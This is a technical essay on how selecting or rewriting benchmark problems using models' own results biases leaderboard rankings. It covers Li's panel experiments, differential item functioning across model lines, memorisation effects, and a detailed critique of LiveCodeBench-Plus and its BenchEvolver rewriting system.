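A panel of several models should dilute the effect of any one base model, unless many of its members are related. Li tested this on archived BigCodeBench results for seven model lines. In each line, some models never voted, and Li measured how their scores depended on the votes of other models in the same line.

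Each comparison used two panels of eight. The concentrated panel had four members from the line under study. The spread panel kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar strength from lines not already on the panel. Both panels voted with their answers to one prompt format, and Li scored the non-voting models on the other. Li then subtracted the change in scores for similar models whose lines had the same number of seats on both panels.

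The non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the concentrated panel's kept set (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The loss was statistically significant for six of the seven lines, ranging from 0.33 to 1.0 points, but not for Mistral, where the estimate was 0.40. Only the Qwen line had enough models to test a 16-member panel with eight members from one line, and the estimated loss there, 0.40 points, was also not statistically significant.

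The result is good evidence that votes from related models affect a model's score, because the panels were similar in strength and the scored models had not voted. But the effect is small. A loss of 0.66 points is about one of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, and can only reverse the order of models that were nearly tied.

### Ranking tests on released benchmarks

Li also compared four released subsets with the larger benchmarks they came from. The table gives the number of model pairs whose order differed between the subset and the larger benchmark, and the range this number falls in for 95% of random subsets of the same size.

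| Subset | Models compared | Pairs | Changed order | Random subsets | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | All | 276 | 4 | 1–9 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 276 | 2 | 0–6 | 0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | All | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |
| MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro | Panel members and unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |
| MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro | The same, at least 30% on kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | 0 |
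| MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro | The same, plus descendants of panel members | 11,781 | 909 | not computed | 36 |

Of the three code subsets, only BigCodeBench-Hard was filtered by model results. Tasks for SWE-bench Lite were selected by scope, and tasks for SWE-bench Verified were reviewed by people. The two SWE-bench results therefore show how much a ranking changes when tasks are filtered by something other than solve rate, and they are not evidence that solve-rate filters are harmless.

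BigCodeBench-Hard is a mild example of such a filter because it uses a large panel of models and also selects tasks on other criteria. About 8% of model pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets, though near the top. The test could also have missed real reversals, because it counted a pair only if one model was clearly better on the 148 Hard tasks and the other was clearly better on all 1,140, using a threshold strict enough to account for thousands of comparisons.

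In the MMLU-Pro results, 261 pairs among the panel members and unrelated models changed order, compared with at most about 39 for random subsets. Most of these changes involved weak models. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on all the MMLU questions scored between 24% and 27% on the kept ones, where guessing gives 25%, so their order on the kept questions is close to random. Among models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, a cut-off that Li chose after seeing the results, the number of changes was within the range expected from random subsets.

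The 36 established reversals appeared only when Li added 79 models built on members of the panel. In every reversal, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose family had four of the panel's eight votes.

The kept questions are harder than a random selection, which might have hurt the Llama-2 descendants for reasons unrelated to the panel. Li therefore compared the kept set with subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and the distribution of correct answers. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model, 315 changed order in the kept set, compared with 34 to 44 in the matched subsets. Difficulty alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

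One would expect this result if the Llama-2 votes had removed the questions that the line was good at. It isn't proof, because the builders' later review may also have contributed, and the matched subsets were still slightly easier than the kept set.

### Problems that favour one model line

A panel can put a line of models at a disadvantage only if some problems suit that line better than others. People who design exams for humans have long looked for such questions. For example, a mathematics problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket, even if they are just as good at mathematics. This is called *differential item functioning*, which means that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* lists an application to diagnostic interviews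 for depression.

The same analysis works for language models if the groups are model lines. Li summarises a 2026 study by Hansol Lee and colleagues, who compared descendants of Llama and Qwen with equal total scores. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions strongly favoured one line. The researchers then used two features of each question to predict which line it would favour. On two of the benchmarks, choosing questions by those features could turn a near-tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for either line.

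Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether questions that favour one family of models decide close rankings. They sorted models into five families and estimated how much each question favoured a family after allowing for the models' abilities. They then kept the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured any family, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They chose these questions using models from half of the developers, scored only models from the other half on them, and then swapped the halves.

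The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. But among pairs of models from different lines that had been within one point of each other, 31–47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11–25% in random subsets of the same length and mix. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about equal. Pairs from the same line also changed order more often than in random subsets, though less so than pairs from different lines, so part of the effect does not depend on whether the models come from different lines.

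No line gained on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang also had two language models look for types of content that distinguish the uneven questions, but none held up. A benchmark builder therefore can't easily spot these questions by reading them.

All this evidence comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning, mostly multiple choice, so it may overstate the effect for code. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. A small Phi-3 model answered 3,253 correctly and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. On a benchmark made up of only the questions the Phi model failed, the DeepSeek model would score 43% and the Phi model zero. Keeping only the questions the DeepSeek model failed would almost exactly reverse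 those scores.

Some of this disagreement comes from the answer format. On one task in that collection, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while another model did the reverse. When a model has to write a program that passes hidden tests, it can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

Leading coding systems also solve mostly the same problems. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of top systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the stronger system typically solved 93.5% of the problems that the weaker one did. If the solved problems were unrelated, the figure would be about 77%. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 problems, and 378 of those were the same. If a filter kept only the 104 problems that one of them failed, that system would score 0% and the other would score 17%, with 18 solved. This gap is large for two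 tied systems, but much smaller than the 43 points in the Phi and DeepSeek example.

### When models have memorised different problems

One model may solve a problem that another can't because the two have different skills. It can also happen because they were trained on different data and so have seen different solutions. An invented benchmark of 100 problems shows what a filter does when models remember different solutions.

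In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, models A and B solve the same 50 by skill. A has also memorised the solutions to 20 of the remaining problems, and B has memorised the solutions to a different 20. Neither can solve the last 10. Model C has memorised nothing but is more skilled. It solves the 50 problems that A and B solve by skill, half of the 20 that A memorised, half of the 20 that B memorised, and half of the last 10.

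| Filter | Problems kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Drop what A solves | 30 | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| Drop what B solves | 30 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| Drop what both A and B solve | 50 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Drop what A or B solves | 10 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A and B are equally skilled and equally contaminated, but filtering by A alone puts B 67 points ahead because it removes every problem A had memorised and none of those B had memorised. The filter also moves B above C, although C would do far better on new problems. A builder who saw only the remaining problems might conclude that B was the best of the three at hard problems, even though B had memorised every one it solved.

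Running A again would not help, because it would reproduce the same memorised solutions. Models built on A would probably be affected too, since they inherit what A memorised in pretraining. Differences in what models have memorised could therefore explain some of the losses that related models share, though none of the experiments above tested for this.

Filtering with both A and B restores their tie and puts C first again. But if the builder drops only the problems that both solve, all of A and B's remaining successes come from memory, compared with 20 of their 70 solved problems in the full set.

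The example assumes that no problem was memorised by both models. If A and B had memorised the same 20, filtering by A would remove all of them and affect both models equally. Real models probably share some memorised problems but not all, because their developers draw on many of the same websites but collect data at different times. In the time-window tests on LeetCode, scores dropped sharply for some models and not at all for others, which suggests that the amount memorised can vary considerably between models.

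### Choosing the panel

A larger panel reduces the effect of a model's own vote, but not reliably that of its relatives, the other models in its line. In Li's experiments with random panels, relatives added 0.09 to 0.25 points to a model's loss on BigCodeBench and 0.25 to 1.26 points on MMLU. These additions did not shrink along with the model's own penalty, because a larger random panel also contains more relatives. Going from 8 models to 64 helps much less if half of the new members are versions of Llama.

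In the BigCodeBench experiment, spreading the seats across lines removed most of the concentration, and the lines that gained a seat usually lost only 0.05 to 0.26 points. Nobody has tested whether the resulting ranking is more accurate. Builders also have to decide what counts as a separate line. Li went by the models' names, which may not show that one developer started from another's base model or trained on its outputs.

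AutoCodeBench used DeepSeek models in several roles, which could have affected DeepSeek's scores in opposite directions. Chou and colleagues filtered the problems with one DeepSeek model, which may have put other DeepSeek models at a disadvantage. But DeepSeek-V3 had written the problem statements, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 checked the tests against them. That check could favour DeepSeek models by keeping problems that R1 interprets as the tests require. The published scores are not enough to separate these effects. Filtering with models from several developers would have reduced any disadvantage from the filter, but it would have required more runs.

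Builders can prevent a model's own results from influencing which problems it is scored on by selecting problems with some developers' models and scoring only the others. To score every developer's models, they can do this twice and swap the groups, as Zheng and Yang did. The two groups are then scored on different problems, so scores are comparable only within a group. A leaderboard that has to rank OpenAI's best model against Google's therefore cannot put them in separate groups. Related models may also still have some influence on the selection, because many developers release models built on another developer's base model.

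Scoring only models that were not on the filtering panel is simpler, and Phang and colleagues advise against judging a set's difficulty by the performance of the model used to filter it. But benchmark builders tend to pick the strongest available models for the panel, and those are the ones people most want to compare. Filtering with slightly older models would keep the newest ones off the panel, though it would still include their predecessors.

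### Publishing who voted and how

A benchmark builder who cannot keep the panel off the leaderboard can at least label its members, so that readers don't treat a small gap between a panel member and a model outside the panel as a difference in ability. Li recommends also reporting models from the same families as panel members separately, and stating whether the scored answers are the ones used for filtering. These disclosures take almost no effort, but they don't show readers how large the penalty is. The penalty may also differ between two panel members, since one may have more related models on the panel.

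Publishing the votes would let readers measure the effect. The builder would release each panel member's result on every candidate problem, including the dropped ones, along with the threshold and how ties were handled. Readers could then remove a model's vote, or the votes of every model in its line, rebuild the kept set and check whether the ranking holds. To compare a panel member with a model outside the panel, they could include both models' votes or neither's. The text of the dropped problems could stay private, because the calculation needs only an identifier and a pass or fail for each attempt.

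MMLU-Pro's votes are not available, so Li could not tell whether the panel or the later review had hurt the Llama-2 descendants. SWE-bench's maintainers publish results for each problem, so Liu and colleagues could analyse 254 submissions without running any models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluation in general needs results at this level of detail, because many faults in a benchmark cannot be diagnosed from total scores.

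The records have to identify the models too. Only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had a single usable model tag, and some tags spelled the same model's name differently. For coding agents, the builder should also name the software that runs the model. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems depending on that software, so two panel members that use the same model may produce quite different results.

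## LiveCodeBench-Plus as a test of these ideas

A benchmark builder can make the problems that models solve harder instead of dropping them. In June 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and Tsinghua University did this with LiveCodeBench problems in *BenchEvolver* and released the result as LiveCodeBench-Plus. They used models' results to choose which problems to rewrite, which rewritten versions to accept and which accepted versions to include, so the benchmark is susceptible to most of the effects described so far.

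### Changing the solution first

New wording alone rarely makes a problem harder. *UniCode* (2025), an earlier system for generating contest problems, found that changing the background story or adding distracting details did not make problems more challenging. The Berkeley and Tsinghua system therefore starts from the reference solution. It uses one model as the writer and two others, or the writer and one other, as a target panel. Each original problem is called a *seed*, and the system works through these steps:

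1. The writer changes the seed's reference solution so that the old method no longer works.
2. It writes a statement to fit the new solution, and a program that generates test inputs. Running the new solution on those inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. A model that has only the statement writes a slow but simple solution, and a model also works out the printed examples directly from the statement. If the results disagree with the new solution, the system tries up to three repairs before rejecting the variant.
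4. Each panel model attempts the variant four times. The system accepts the variant only if the pooled solve rate makes it at least one difficulty level harder than the seed, and no easier than the version it came from.
5. An accepted variant becomes the starting point for the next one. A seed gets at most ten rounds and three accepted variants.

The writer also receives a summary of the panel's past mistakes, described in its instructions as "reasoning errors to exploit". The system therefore searches for problems that these particular models fail, whereas an ordinary filter can only select from existing problems.

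Other rewriting methods have different aims. *Make Benchmarks Live Again* builds new questions around weaknesses it finds in current models, but does not try to make every question harder.

### From Copy Arrays to XOR-Linked Sequence

The seed "Copy Arrays" gives a list of numbers and an allowed range for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within those ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Keeping the differences means shifting every number by the same amount *d*. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, every range allows a shift of 0 or 1, so the answer is 2. In general, each position allows one unbroken interval of shifts, and a program only has to count the shifts that all the intervals share.

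The variant, "XOR-Linked Sequence", replaces the differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. Choosing the first number, *x*, still determines all the others:

copy[*i*] = *x* XOR *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = original[*i*] XOR original[0]

With the same list and ranges, the four positions allow these values of *x*:

| Position | *p*ᵢ | Permitted range | Values of *x* allowed |
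|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1–2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2–3 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 1, 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4–5 | 0, 1 |

Only *x* = 1 satisfies all four, so the answer is 1. The third position allows 1 and 6 but nothing in between, so the old method, which kept only the lowest and highest permitted values, would wrongly include 2 to 5. A correct solution can work through *x* one binary digit at a time. It can also split each range into blocks of numbers that share their leading binary digits, because XOR moves each block as a whole.

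According to the *BenchEvolver* project page, the panel solved the seed in all eight attempts and the variant in four of eight. The variant is a sound problem that needs a different algorithm. But the pooled figure does not show whether both models had trouble with it or only one did, and the acceptance rule treats both cases the same.

### Which problems the final set contains

The researchers started with 52 medium and 80 hard problems. These are all the medium and hard problems that the sixth LiveCodeBench release added, according to the breakdown in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026). For the medium problems, the panel was GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the variants. For the hard problems, the panel was GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants.

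| | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems tested | 52 | 80 | 132 |
| Saturated | 31 | 57 | 88 |
| Saturated, with at least one accepted variant | 23 | 43 | 66 |
| Accepted variants | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Variants in the final set | 20 | 44 | 64 |

"Saturated" here describes a single problem that the panel nearly always solves. The system's settings define it as difficulty level 1 or 2, based on the panel's solve rate, but *BenchEvolver* does not state which solve rates those levels cover, so another builder could not reproduce the selection exactly. On the seeds that produced variants, the panel averaged about 92% for medium problems and 96% for hard ones, so the rule probably allowed an occasional failure.

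A variant entered the final set if human reviewers gave it at least 3 out of 5 for quality and novelty, and if its pooled solve rate across eight models was between 0.05 and 0.75. With four attempts per model, that means 2 to 24 passes out of 32. Together, these conditions removed 29% of the accepted variants. The researchers then added 27 original problems with a pooled solve rate of at most 0.75, bringing the total to 91. They mention no lower limit for the originals, so there may be some that no model solves.

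The paper says that the 27 retained problems came from "the original LiveCodeBench-v6 subset", which most likely means the 132 problems in the table, so retention would be 20%. One caption calls them "original hard" problems, and if that refers to the difficulty label, retention was 27 of 80, or 34%. It would be under 3% of all 1,055 problems in the sixth release, but nothing suggests that the researchers tested all of those.

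Filtering alone would therefore have left 27 problems. With the mix of solve rates in the earlier worked example, a model's score has a standard error of about 7 points on 27 problems and about 4 on 91. Rewriting made the benchmark harder without leaving so few problems that almost no comparison would be reliable.

### How much harder the variants are

Across the eight models, average pass@1 fell from 87.0% on the hard seeds to 45.7% on their variants, and from 96.5% to 69.6% on the medium ones. The table lists the results for the hard problems and for the final set:

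| Model | Part in making the variants | Hard seeds | Hard variants | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 97.1% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Writer and panel, hard | 96.5% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Panel, hard | 94.8% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 87.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | None | 74.4% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Writer and panel, medium | 82.0% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
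| GPT-5.4-mini | Panel, medium | 79.7% | 21.7% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 83.7% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

Part of the fall in the panel models' scores could be regression to the mean, because the system chose seeds that the panel solved and variants that it failed. This does not apply to the six models outside the hard panel, but their scores still fell by 40.9 points on average, compared with 42.4 for the two panel members. The variants are therefore much harder for other models too.

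Rewriting the hard seeds widened the gap between the best and worst of the eight models from 22.7 points to 40.6. But it did not widen the gap among the best five, which spanned 13.4 points on the hard seeds and 12.6 on their variants. On the medium problems, the span of the best five grew from 4.3 points to 12.9.

### Whether the leading models can be told apart

Scores on the final set range from 27.5% to 62.6%. The researchers describe this as clear discrimination among strong models, which is true of the full range. Akhtar and colleagues' proposed saturation index is about 0.64 for these results, compared with 0.94 for the LiveCodeBench leaderboard at Vals AI.

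The gap between first and second place is 3.5 points, about three problems. How large a gap must be to exceed sampling error depends on how similar the two models' results are on each problem. The paper reports only total scores, but the solve rates from the earlier worked example give two reference points. If exactly the same problems were difficult for both models, the only sampling error would come from random variation across the four attempts, and a gap would need to be about 5.5 points to be significant at the 95% level. If the models' results were unrelated, it would need to be about 10.9 points.

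| Comparison | Gap | Larger than 5.5 | Larger than 10.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | no | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | no | no |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.1 | no | no |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.6 | yes | yes |

None of the top four models can be reliably separated from its neighbour in the ranking, though GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because some variants come from the same seed problem. In one example from the paper, the seed problem is to find the largest value that occurs exactly once in a list. One variant applies this to parts of the list, and another to paths through a tree. A model that is good at one variant is likely to be good at the other, so the two provide less information than two unrelated problems would.

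Test settings also affect the models' ranking. To limit cost and delay, the researchers ran the GPT models at medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek at high effort and the Gemini models with adaptive reasoning. Every request had a 600-second limit. GPT-5.5 might lead by more at higher effort, and the scores do not compare each developer's best result.

The ranking also depends on the mix of problems. Averaged over all 90 accepted variants, Qwen 3.7 Max ranks third with 61.9%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 59.3%. On LiveCodeBench-Plus, GPT-5.4 ranks third with 54.1% and Qwen ranks fifth with 47.5%. To get from the first set to the second, the researchers dropped 26 variants and added the 27 originals. The added originals are the more likely cause of the switch, since Qwen did worse than any other model on the hard seeds. Neither order is well established, but the final choice of problems shifted the gap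 between the two models by about nine points.

### What the selection could have done to the ranking

The last filter kept variants whose solve rate, pooled across all eight models in the final table, was between 0.05 and 0.75. Pooling all eight avoids singling out any one of them, as a filter based on only some would, but it does affect comparisons with a model tested later. Removing variants that the eight usually solve would tend to favour a newcomer with different strengths, but removing variants they almost never solve could hurt a stronger newcomer that might have been the first to solve some of them. The direction of the own-vote penalty is guaranteed only for filters with one attempt per model and no lower limit, so it can't be assumed here.

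The pooling also gives some developers more influence than others. Of the eight models, three are from OpenAI, three are from Google, and one each is from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. If the OpenAI models share a strength, they could pass a variant that suits it up to 12 times, half of the 24 passes that the ceiling allows. This could put models from OpenAI and Google at a slight disadvantage to those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but nobody has measured it.

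The earlier selection by the target panels probably has a stronger effect, because the system searched for their failures. It should lower the scores of panel members and perhaps of related models. Li measured such an effect on related models at 0.66 points, less than one of these 91 problems contributes to a score. But that figure comes from choosing among existing tasks, and an active search for failures could produce a larger effect.

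The two Gemini models also wrote the variants, which might have helped them. A model may interpret its own phrasing better than other models do, and its reference solution may reflect its own reading of an ambiguous sentence. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that in translation tests, models can gain an advantage on material they generated, especially in languages they handle less well. *Silencer* (2025) found a similar bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding, but also found that some models score too low on model-generated benchmarks, so the bias does not always favour the model tested.

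The scores are compatible with an advantage for the models that wrote the variants, but do not establish one. On the medium problems, the writer, Gemini 3 Flash, lost 20.9 points between seeds and variants, while GPT-5.4-mini, the other panel member, lost 36.4. On the hard problems, the writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 39.7 and GPT-5.4 lost 45.1. But GPT-5.5, which had no part in making the variants, lost less than either writer. Among the other models that had no part in it, losses on the hard problems ranged from 15.8 points for Qwen to 60.5 for DeepSeek. This spread is large enough to hide a bias of a few points in either direction.

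*BenchEvolver* stresses that the writers' own scores fall on the problems they write. This shows that a model can write problems that are hard for it, which matters for the researchers' aim of generating tasks without a stronger model. But a writer may still have an advantage on its own variants, since its score might fall by 20 points on those and by 30 on another model's. The researchers could measure this advantage with variants they already have from a separate experiment, in which GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote variants of the same 65 seeds. Scoring each model on its own variants and on the others' would show how much a writer gains from being tested on its own, if the three sets were equally hard for models that wrote none of them.

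### Why Claude was not on the panel

The researchers left Anthropic's Claude models off the target panels because they did slightly worse on the seeds' benchmarks. The paper argues that including them could have steered the search toward failures specific to Claude instead of problems that are generally hard for models at that level.

Suppose one of three panel members failed a variant in all four attempts while the other two always solved it. The pooled solve rate would be 67%, and the system might accept a variant that was hard for only one model. The system could then make progress easily by finding more problems of the kind that this model fails. *EvoBench* (2026), which applies a similar method to environmental modelling, guards against this by keeping only failures that several models share.

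But the two-model panels have the same weakness. If Gemini 3.1 Pro always fails a variant and GPT-5.4 always solves it, the pooled solve rate is 50%, which may be low enough for the variant to count as harder. Leaving Claude out kept failures specific to Claude from influencing the search, but variants could still be selected because of failures specific to GPT or Gemini. Requiring every model in the panel to fail more often on the variant than on the seed would have addressed the problem for all three developers.

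This one decision probably favours Claude. Selecting problems that a panel of models fails targets the weaknesses of those models, and a model left off the panel avoids this. If a Claude model and a GPT model were equally good at hard problems in general, this step would probably put the Claude model ahead on the variants.

The choice of panel does not necessarily mean that Claude would score too high on LiveCodeBench-Plus. Gemini models wrote all the variants, which could work against Claude, and the later filter used none of Claude's results. The published table includes no Claude model, so there is no score to examine. To measure the panel's effect, the researchers would have to build variants from the same seeds with and without Claude on the panel, then compare fresh results. The choice is also not evidence that they meant to favour anyone, since they gave a technical reason for it and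 it probably made the test harder for the models they included.

### Checks for broken variants

Selecting variants that models fail can concentrate broken variants, as it does with ordinary problems. Starting from the solution helps prevent this. With GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, the full system produced accepted variants for 45 of the 65 seeds, and 97.7% of the variants were valid. A version that started from the problem statement instead produced accepted variants for 29 seeds, and 79.3% were valid. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in writing these variants, judged their validity.

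When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the variants, 89.9% were valid, compared with 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a separate group of 30 seeds. If those rates held for the 20 medium and 44 hard variants in the final set, respectively, three or four of the 64 would be broken. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by about that many problems. The true number of broken variants is probably lower, because human reviewers checked each variant for correctness and the lower limit on solve rates removed those that almost no model passed. The paper gives no error rate for the final set.

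The researchers also ran a blind review of 207 variants and the 72 seeds they came from, a wider pool than LiveCodeBench-Plus itself. Six experienced competitive programmers each received small groups of problems without knowing which was the seed or which model had written the others. For 65% of the problems, two reviewers gave independent ratings.

| | Seeds | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.83 |
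| Novelty (1–5) | 2.21 | 3.10 |
| Difficulty (1–5) | 1.83 | 3.21 |
| Estimated Codeforces rating, median | 1125 | 2100 |

The variants' higher clarity is good evidence that most of them are not hard merely because their statements are vague, though a clearly stated problem can still have a wrong expected answer. The reviewers also found 30 kinds of algorithm in the variants, compared with 19 in the seeds. Some reviewers may have recognised the seeds, which come from well-known contest sites, and this could have lowered their novelty ratings for the seeds.

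The difficulty estimates are hard to reconcile with the models' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a listed rating of 2887, so by the Elo formula it should solve about 99% of problems rated 2100, but it solved 78.6% of the medium variants and 56.8% of the hard ones. Many of the hard variants are presumably well above the median, and the 600-second limit may have cut off some attempts that would have succeeded. Another likely reason is that the system kept variants because models failed them, which favours problems that are harder for models than for people. If so, the reviewers' ratings and the models' scores are both right, but a low score on LiveCodeBench-Plus is weaker evidence of how a model compares with human contestants than a low score on ordinary contest problems.

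### Public release and training on variants

The variants were new when the researchers published them, so a model trained earlier could not have memorised them. Remembering a seed's solution would not help much, since the system is designed to make that solution fail. The 27 originals lack this protection, because the sixth LiveCodeBench release ends in April 2025 and all 27 had therefore been public for more than a year.

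The researchers released LiveCodeBench-Plus on Hugging Face, along with the code for *BenchEvolver*. From June 2026 on, developers could collect the variants, deliberately or not, so a model with a later training cutoff may have been trained on them. Anyone can also use the code to produce many similar problems for training.

The researchers did this themselves. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write 586 variants of older LiveCodeBench problems, then trained the same model on them with reinforcement learning. None of the seeds came from the sixth release's new problems, which they used for testing. The table gives the best pass@1 reached during training, averaged over two runs:

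| Training problems | 80 hard problems added in release 6 | 35 medium variants by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 30.5% |
| 880 original problems | 45.1% | 33.7% |
| 586 variants | 47.6% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 37.3% |

Training on variants raised the score by 7.6 points on ordinary contest problems and by 7.8 on another model's variants, so the model seems to have gained general skill. It beat training on the originals by 2.5 points on the ordinary problems and by 4.6 on the variants. Some of the larger advantage on variants may come from getting used to the style of generated problems, but the test sets are small, and picking the best point in each training run slightly inflates all the gains. A developer who trains on many such variants could therefore gain a few points on LiveCodeBench-Plus without using any of its problems, and a search of the training data for copies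 would not reveal it.

In the longer term, LiveCodeBench-Plus proposes a "living benchmark" that regularly generates and checks new problems and keeps some tests private. New variants would limit the damage from exposure. But each version would depend on the models that wrote and selected it, so evaluators tracking progress would have to rerun older models every time.
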